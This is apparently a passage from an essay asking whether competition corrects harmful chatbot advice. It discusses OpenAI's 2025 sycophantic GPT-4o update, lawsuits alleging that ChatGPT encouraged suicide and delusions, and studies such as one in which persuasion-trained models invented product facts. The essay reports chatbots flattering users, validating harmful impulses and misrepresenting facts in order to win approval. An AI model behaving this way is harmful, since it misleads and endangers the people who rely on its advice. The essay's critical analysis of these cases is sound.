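An AI company might not have to wait for its users to discover a delayed harm. A company with 1.2 billion users can compare two groups of 8,150 people, which a village is too small to do, and the groups together would be only about one user in 74,000. It can also assign versions at random, as Merck did with its pills, so that the groups are otherwise alike. Every conversation is recorded, so nobody has to remember what the advice was.

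Companies have already used these powers. Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations, which let them measure patterns that occurred in fewer than one in 1,000. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, a pattern that people could not have detected by surveying friends and neighbours. In June 2025 the company withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automatic monitoring had found a rise in flagged content. OpenAI did this without customers having to leave, and far faster than any custom could have corrected the problem.

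This is a strong argument that AI harms could be discovered sooner than those of cigarettes or Vioxx. It works best for harms that appear in the conversation itself. The company can count a flagged message the day someone writes it, but the conversation about the franchise looks fine, and the company doesn't learn that the business failed unless its owner comes back and says so.

In 2005, Graham and colleagues published a study of Vioxx that covered about 1.4 million members of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health system. Kaiser had records of both the drugs its members took and their hospital admissions for heart attacks. A chatbot company usually knows what advice it gave but not what happened to the users afterwards.

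OpenAI is beginning to get data that could show delayed harm from ChatGPT's advice. Its *ChatGPT release notes* describe features that let Americans connect their bank accounts, credit reports and health data to ChatGPT. The finance feature began reaching free users in October 2026. If 16,300 users with connected credit reports agreed to an experiment, OpenAI could give half of them a version of ChatGPT that offers more cautious financial advice, then check a year later who had missed payments. But people who connected their accounts to get a budget may not want to take part.

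Tests before release can't catch harms that take time to appear. Before launching GPT-5.5, OpenAI ran its safety evaluations, brought in outside testers and collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. These checks can find dangerous answers, but nobody involved has yet lived with the advice. A company that holds user data also doesn't necessarily use it to look for harm. For example, according to the August 2026 release notes, ChatGPT's plugin recommendations now favour plugins that "people keep using after installation".

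### How chatbot harms have surfaced so far

Most of the serious harms attributed to chatbots became public through families, reporters and lawyers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company agreed to settle in January 2026. In June 2025 the *New York Times* described people whose conversations with ChatGPT had fed their delusions. Adam Raine died in April 2025 at 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. That August his parents filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thinking. OpenAI denies responsibility.

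Later suits include one by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. The estate claims that ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge ruled in April 2026 that this suit could proceed alongside one brought in state court for his mother's estate. The state suit had been joined with a dozen other cases against OpenAI. The judge ruled on whether the two suits overlapped and did not decide what caused the deaths. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports that a mother has also sued over her daughter's suicide.

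Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three further suits on 16 October. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that two of the plaintiffs say months of conversations with ChatGPT made them psychotic. The third suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), he had used ChatGPT for nearly three years, mostly for things like homework and hiking routes. In January 2026 he began asking it about Stoic philosophy, and his parents allege that over three months it led him toward nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way. He died in April. No court has tested the family's claims.

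The case shows how hard it is to attribute a harm to a particular version of a model. OpenAI updated or replaced ChatGPT's everyday model four times between 22 January and 16 March 2026. The boy may have talked to several models, all called ChatGPT, and by the time his parents sued, the company had moved on to GPT-6.

In the suit closest to ordinary advice, described in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy claim that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for tapering off the drug that controlled her seizures. If they are right, the advice killed her, but OpenAI's usage figures would show only that one customer had stopped logging in.

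Regulators have mostly asked questions. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. But Florida has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

Harm from chatbots has reached the courts quickly compared with harm from tobacco. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the Raines sued less than three years later. Transcripts help because a family can read what the chatbot wrote, whereas nobody could show which cigarette had caused a tumour. But complaints about a chatbot's style reach the company even faster. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, some paying users objected, and the company restored it within about a week. OpenAI (2026), announcing the model's final retirement, explained that these users had said they liked its conversational style and needed more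 time to switch. The Raines sued over the same model later that August, more than four months after their son's death.

Lawsuits also can't show how common a harm is. The World Health Organization puts suicides at about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, more than 100,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect, and some would have talked to it shortly before. ChatGPT may also have prevented some suicides, which wouldn't lead to lawsuits. Learning whether it makes suicide more or less common would require comparing rates. By the same formula as before, detecting a 10% rise, or about 10,000 more deaths a year, would take two groups of roughly 18 million people followed for a year, and a way of knowing which of them had died.

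## Whether companies and competition correct the filter

The fourth premise of the market argument is that AI companies keep the chatbot versions that retain users and drop the others. A company has to decide which version to release every few months, though it may never learn how most of its chatbot's advice turned out. The best-documented of these decisions is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, and employees later talked to reporters.

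### The version that won the test

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update reaches users. During training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The candidate model then goes through automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, safety tests, and "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. Finally, OpenAI runs an A/B test on a small number of users and records their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they prefer, and how much they use the product.

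The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. Besides praising people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives more detail about the tests, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

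The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users too much. OpenAI confirms that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. But its release process had no sycophancy test to quantify their impression, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI released HH because the users who had tried it liked it.

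Consistent with the fourth premise, the company measured which of several variants brought people back and kept that one, but within three days it had decided that this was a mistake.

The case for listening to OpenAI's testers was less clear at the time than it looks in hindsight. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out that strange models are common in development, that testers can convince themselves either that a model is fine or that something is wrong with it, and that the testers' doubts about this one conflicted with many favourable scores. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and neither the company nor the reporters say how often testers had felt uneasy about the others. If they had felt uneasy every time, this warning would have carried little information.

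### Complaints instead of departures

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Its most vocal users complained immediately. One mockingly asked whether a café selling soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, objected that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. Late on Sunday the company changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

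Defenders of the market can fairly count this in their favour, since the faulty product was on sale for a few days, compared with five years for Vioxx. But neither account reports that users left, and a few days would have been too short for retention to show much. The only figures on returning users came from the A/B test and favoured HH, which OpenAI later withdrew because people complained about it in public.

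The test and the complaints may both have been accurate, because an average over test users can favour a version that a minority finds unbearable, and that minority is more likely to post about it. The complaints also worked because anyone could see the fault in a single answer. When a chatbot tells a woman that her brother is overreacting, she has no reason to post the answer because it doesn't look absurd.

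The version that OpenAI restored also had flaws. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described it as more balanced. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the restored version, a March update called GG. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. Like its customers, the company had to accept a model's manner along with its skills.

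GG became the default again for hundreds of millions of people a day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't establish that the model caused the crises or how common such crises are, but they show that reversing the update had not settled whether GG's remaining flattery was safe. If users prefer a moderate amount of flattery, we would expect their complaints to lead to the removal of HH but not GG.

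### The model that users wanted back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. A team from Stanford University and Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, compared the two models in October. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and suited its advice to the condition, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

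Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within about a week and didn't retire it until February 2026.

The version users recovered was not HH, the faulty model, and those who protested may have missed the chatbot's humour or prose rather than its flattery. They were also a self-selected group of unknown size. Still, the episode is evidence against the idea that users' complaints reliably push a company toward better advice. Complaints pushed OpenAI away from flattery in April, but in August some pushed it away from a model that outside experts considered safer.

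Users' choices also did not produce GPT-5's improvements. OpenAI made the model less validating in response to the results of its study with the MIT Media Lab, the reaction to HH, reports of users' disturbing conversations, and strange emails it had received in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Some of its customers liked the product less as a result.

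That hurt OpenAI commercially. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. One goal in an accompanying memo was to raise daily users by 5% before the end of the year. The memo doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to bring the flattery back, because a company can meet such a target by making its product more useful. But it can also meet the target by making the product more flattering.

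OpenAI also began letting users choose a personality for ChatGPT, including "candid" and "friendly". This helps people who know they want candour, and it gives users the kind of choice within one product that the market argument assumes they have between products. But someone who picks "friendly" for recipes will probably still have it on when she asks about her marriage.

### What companies say they want and what they earn

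OpenAI's stated aims have changed less than its models. After withdrawing HH, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In August 2025 it said that it cared less about how long people spent using the product than about whether they did what they came to do. By November it described its aim as "healthy engagement", and a spokeswoman repeated that ChatGPT is useful because users come back to it. In all of these statements, OpenAI treats users' satisfaction or return as the evidence that the product helps them.

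Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when he had OpenAI start tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023, some colleagues asked why it would matter whether people used the product. Two years later, the company treated the rate at which users returned daily or weekly as an important measure of its work.

How a company earns its money affects what kinds of use it wants. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and sends 200 messages that each cost half a cent to answer, the company keeps $19. A chattier AI that draws out 20 more messages costs the company another 10 cents and brings in no extra revenue. But if the chattier manner also stops one subscriber in 100 from cancelling, it adds about 19 cents per subscriber in the next month alone. Flat subscriptions therefore reward anything that prevents cancellations, whether good advice or a pleasant manner.

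With advertising, the messages themselves bring in revenue. If the chatbot is free and earns one cent per message from advertisers, the same 20 messages bring in 20 cents and cost 10, so the chattier version makes money even if nobody stays longer. Advertising could also affect the advice. A man who decides to open a café becomes a customer for coffee machines, insurance and loans he wouldn't otherwise need. If a company chose between versions by how much revenue each brought in, it might end up with encouraging answers even if it forbade advertisers any influence over them.

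Business contracts weaken some of these incentives. An employer gains nothing from having its staff flattered, and it can compare what it pays with the work it gets. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that pricing by use rewards continued interaction even when less would be better, but a firm that receives the bill has a reason to notice excessive use. However, employers won't test the advice an assistant gives employees on personal matters such as divorce.

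### Models trained to win customers

Competition could correct a company that gives bad advice, or it could make every company's advice worse. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when a language model learns from an audience's choices, in sales and other settings. It used two small models, one from Meta's Llama series and one from Alibaba's Qwen series.

1. The model wrote two pitches for a product from its description on Amazon, under instructions to stay truthful.
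2. Twenty simulated customers, each with a different biography and all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, commented on the pitches and chose one.
3. The researchers trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version of the training, it also learned to predict the customers' comments.
4. The trained model then competed against the untrained one on 1,024 new products, and GPT-4o checked the pitches for misrepresentation.

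El and Zou did the same with campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. The table gives results for the second version of the training. False content means misrepresentation in the sales task and disinformation in the other two.

| Task | Model | Wins against the untrained model | False content before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
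| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

In five of the six rows, the model became more persuasive and less truthful. One trained model claimed a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description never mentioned. Another raised the number of deaths in a bombing from at least 78 to 80.

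The paper's headline figures sound more dramatic than those in its table. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing is an increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches in every 1,000. The paper pairs this with a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain comes from the other version of the training, where misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. Llama's social media posts became more accurate as they became more popular.

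The results also depend on the simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described by age, education and income instead of a biography. Harmful content increased after training in 18 of 20 comparisons with the first audience, but in only 13 of 20 with the second. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language in campaign statements rose every time. The researchers compared the trained models with untrained ones, so some of the change may come from further training of any kind. Training a model on pitches picked at random would have shown how much the audience's preferences added.

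El and Zou tested one result on people. Participants compared a pitch from the trained Llama model with one from the untrained model, and found the trained model's more persuasive in 520 of 925 cases (56%), almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. This confirms that the training made the pitches more appealing, but it doesn't show that the false claims were the reason.

El and Zou acknowledge that real users, unlike simulated ones, can draw on other knowledge and penalise invented facts. A customer who receives a plastic watch case after reading that it was silicone will return it and may never buy from that shop again. The simulation omits this correction, so its results are too pessimistic for watch cases. They may be more accurate for pension plans, whose buyers won't find out for decades what they bought.

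### Quality that pays for tricks

Competition can also keep users from benefiting from improvements. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete for a platform's recommendations. Each creator can invest in quality, which users value, or in tricks such as misleading headlines, which users dislike. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less investment. The platform shows each user the most engaging item that she would rather see than nothing.

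A simplified version, with one kind of user and tricks that cost next to nothing, shows what follows:

value to the user = 1 + quality − tricks

engagement = quality + tricks

Creators add tricks until the user is barely willing to stay, which happens when tricks equal quality plus 1. An item of quality 1 therefore has 2 units of tricks, and an item of quality 3 has 4. The platform recommends the second item because its engagement is higher, at 7 against 3, but both items are worth zero to the user. If the platform recommended items at random, creators would gain nothing by investing in quality or tricks. Users would then get items with neither, worth 1 each, and would be better off.

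Immorlica and colleagues prove that ranking by engagement can do worse for users than random recommendation. They also prove that better content tends to carry more tricks, and find the same pattern in Twitter data. For chatbots, this means that users will put up with more flattery from a more useful assistant. OpenAI's decision to keep GG for its maths and coding fits this pattern.

In the model, making tricks more expensive can lower quality. If a creator can spend 1 unit in total and tricks are free, she can produce quality of 1. If a unit of tricks costs half as much as a unit of quality, matching tricks to quality uses part of her budget, and she can produce quality of only one third. So if it became harder to keep users through flattery, companies might invest less in being useful, though users might still gain from being flattered less.

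A company that uses A/B tests to choose among its own candidates resembles the platform in this model, since it keeps the most engaging version that users will tolerate. When companies compete, a user can instead choose the assistant that is worth most to her. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that a platform that ranks by engagement may fail to retain users in a competitive market for this reason. But they assume that users know what each item is worth to them and avoid anything that would make them worse off. A user who can't judge her assistant's advice may stay with it even when the advice harms her.

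### When rivals' biases cancel out

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives the strongest theoretical case for competition. In it, Collina, Goel and colleagues prove that a user can do as well as she would with an AI that fully shared her goals, even if no company wants to offer one, provided the companies' goals differ in the right way.

Their example is a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. In our numerical version, two companies each care about patients' health, but each also gains 3 points when the doctor prescribes its own drug and loses 3 when she prescribes its rival's. When the doctor uses company A's assistant, which always recommends A's drug, her patients' health averages 6. An unbiased assistant would recommend each drug half the time and raise the average to 8.

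| What the doctor uses | Patients | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's biased assistant | 6 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| An unbiased assistant | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Company B does better if it offers the unbiased assistant, and the doctor will switch to that assistant because it is better for her patients. The biased assistant therefore can't keep its market position.

The general proof works the same way. Collina and colleagues assume that some weighted average of the companies' goals matches the user's goals to within an error of ε. Each company releases a model, and the user picks the one that serves her best.

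1. Suppose she ends up with less than a perfectly aligned assistant would give her.
2. Any company could offer that assistant instead, and she would choose it.
3. If ε is zero, the companies' gains from this change, weighted in the same way as their goals, add up to her gain, which is positive.
4. At least one company must therefore gain by making the change, so the market had not settled.

When ε isn't zero, she falls short of the ideal by at most 2ε. If we measure how well she does on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, she loses at most 0.1. She doesn't need to know the weights, and no single company has to be close to sharing her goals.

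The assumption about companies' goals is plausible for some biases. If one assistant favours its owner's shop and another favours a rival's, or if they lean toward different political parties, averaging their advice could cancel out much of the bias. But all companies want to keep their users, and averaging doesn't remove a bias that comes from a goal they all share. Suppose flattering advice is worth 6 to the user and candid advice 8, but each company gains another 3 from flattery. Flattery then gives every company 9 and candour gives it 8, so no company has a reason to switch to candour. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy is a concern for the whole industry, and all 54 models in Conlon and Schwardmann's survey leaned toward the user's side.

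There is a way around this objection. In the theorem, a company cares about what the user ends up doing, whether or not she uses its product, but real companies also care a great deal about being chosen. If users could see that candid advice was worth 8 to them and flattering advice 6, the first company to offer candid advice would win customers from companies that flatter, even if it would have preferred to give flattering advice itself.

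That defence, like the theorem, requires the user to work out correctly how well she would do with each assistant. Programmers can come close for code, and a firm can run an evaluation before it signs a contract. For advice on a marriage or a pension, the theorem just assumes that users can do this, which is what the second premise of the market argument asserts. The theorem also assumes that companies commit to a fixed model before the user evaluates it. Real models change every few months, so even a careful comparison may soon be out of date.

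Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of imperfect AIs can match a person's preferences. They had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios, then reworded its instructions in 100 ways to imitate failed attempts at copying those ratings. A weighted mixture of the attempts came closer to the original ratings than the best single attempt did. Mixtures also beat the best single attempt for film ratings and answers to opinion polls. This supports the idea that independent errors cancel out. But the experiments compare ratings and opinions, whereas the theorem is about what companies want, and rewording one model's instructions can't show whether rival companies have the same bias.

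### Measuring what happens afterwards

Competition would work better if companies and users had better evidence about advice. After withdrawing HH, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. Sycophancy tests can catch flattery that users enjoy, but they assess the model's answers, not what happens to people who follow them.

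Anderson and colleagues propose that AI companies offer at least one widely available mode that aims at users' long-term well-being. Companies would also ask people who opt in, days or weeks later, about regret, clarity or progress toward their goals. They would first use the answers to evaluate models and, if the answers proved valid, to train them. They would repeat the evaluations after every major update.

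The number of answers needed is small for a large company. If 10% of users regret following one version's advice and 12% regret following another's, the company would need about 3,830 answers per version, by the formula used earlier for serious debt. Even if only one person in 20 replied, it would need to ask fewer than 80,000 people about each version.

Who replies and what they know are harder problems. People whose plans worked out may be more willing to answer, as with the diet books. Users will also regret bad advice only if they find out it was bad. If a chatbot flatters a woman into believing that her brother was in the wrong, she may have no regrets a month later because she still believes it. Questions about events would be more informative, since she can say whether she and her brother are speaking, and the man with the café plan can say whether he signed the lease and has paid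 the rent.

Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups can be noisy and intrusive, but respond that companies already steer people based on engagement without anyone checking the results. They want the questions to be few and voluntary. They propose follow-ups but don't test them, though the British trial of personal advice and the Kenyan trial of business advice have already shown that researchers can follow up with people after they use a chatbot.

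A follow-up after a month still misses harms that take years to appear. Catching those would require a long test like Facebook's two-year one. The company would keep one habit of the model, such as how readily it disagrees, unchanged for a random group of users while still giving them its improvements in maths or medicine. OpenAI's return of GPT-4o to paying users couldn't replace such a test, because the people who used it had chosen it. A company also can't ethically leave people on a version it has good reason to think is dangerous just to see what happens.

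Outsiders have so far mostly audited chatbots' answers. Common Sense Media and Stanford, for example, compared GPT-4o with GPT-5, and the MIT lab tested GPT-5 with conversations that imitated mental health crises. The lab found a significant improvement, but the model still responded poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. To audit outcomes, outsiders would have to follow real users, which they can't do at scale without the company's help. The company may be reluctant, since plaintiffs can use a study that finds harm as evidence. Anderson and colleagues ask only that providers disclose the aim of each mode and publish how often it endorses or challenges users, so that others can see whether an update has changed those rates.

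Even a well-designed mode helps only the people who turn it on. Many of the people whom flattery harms most may not do so, and Anderson and colleagues would leave them with the ordinary version by default.
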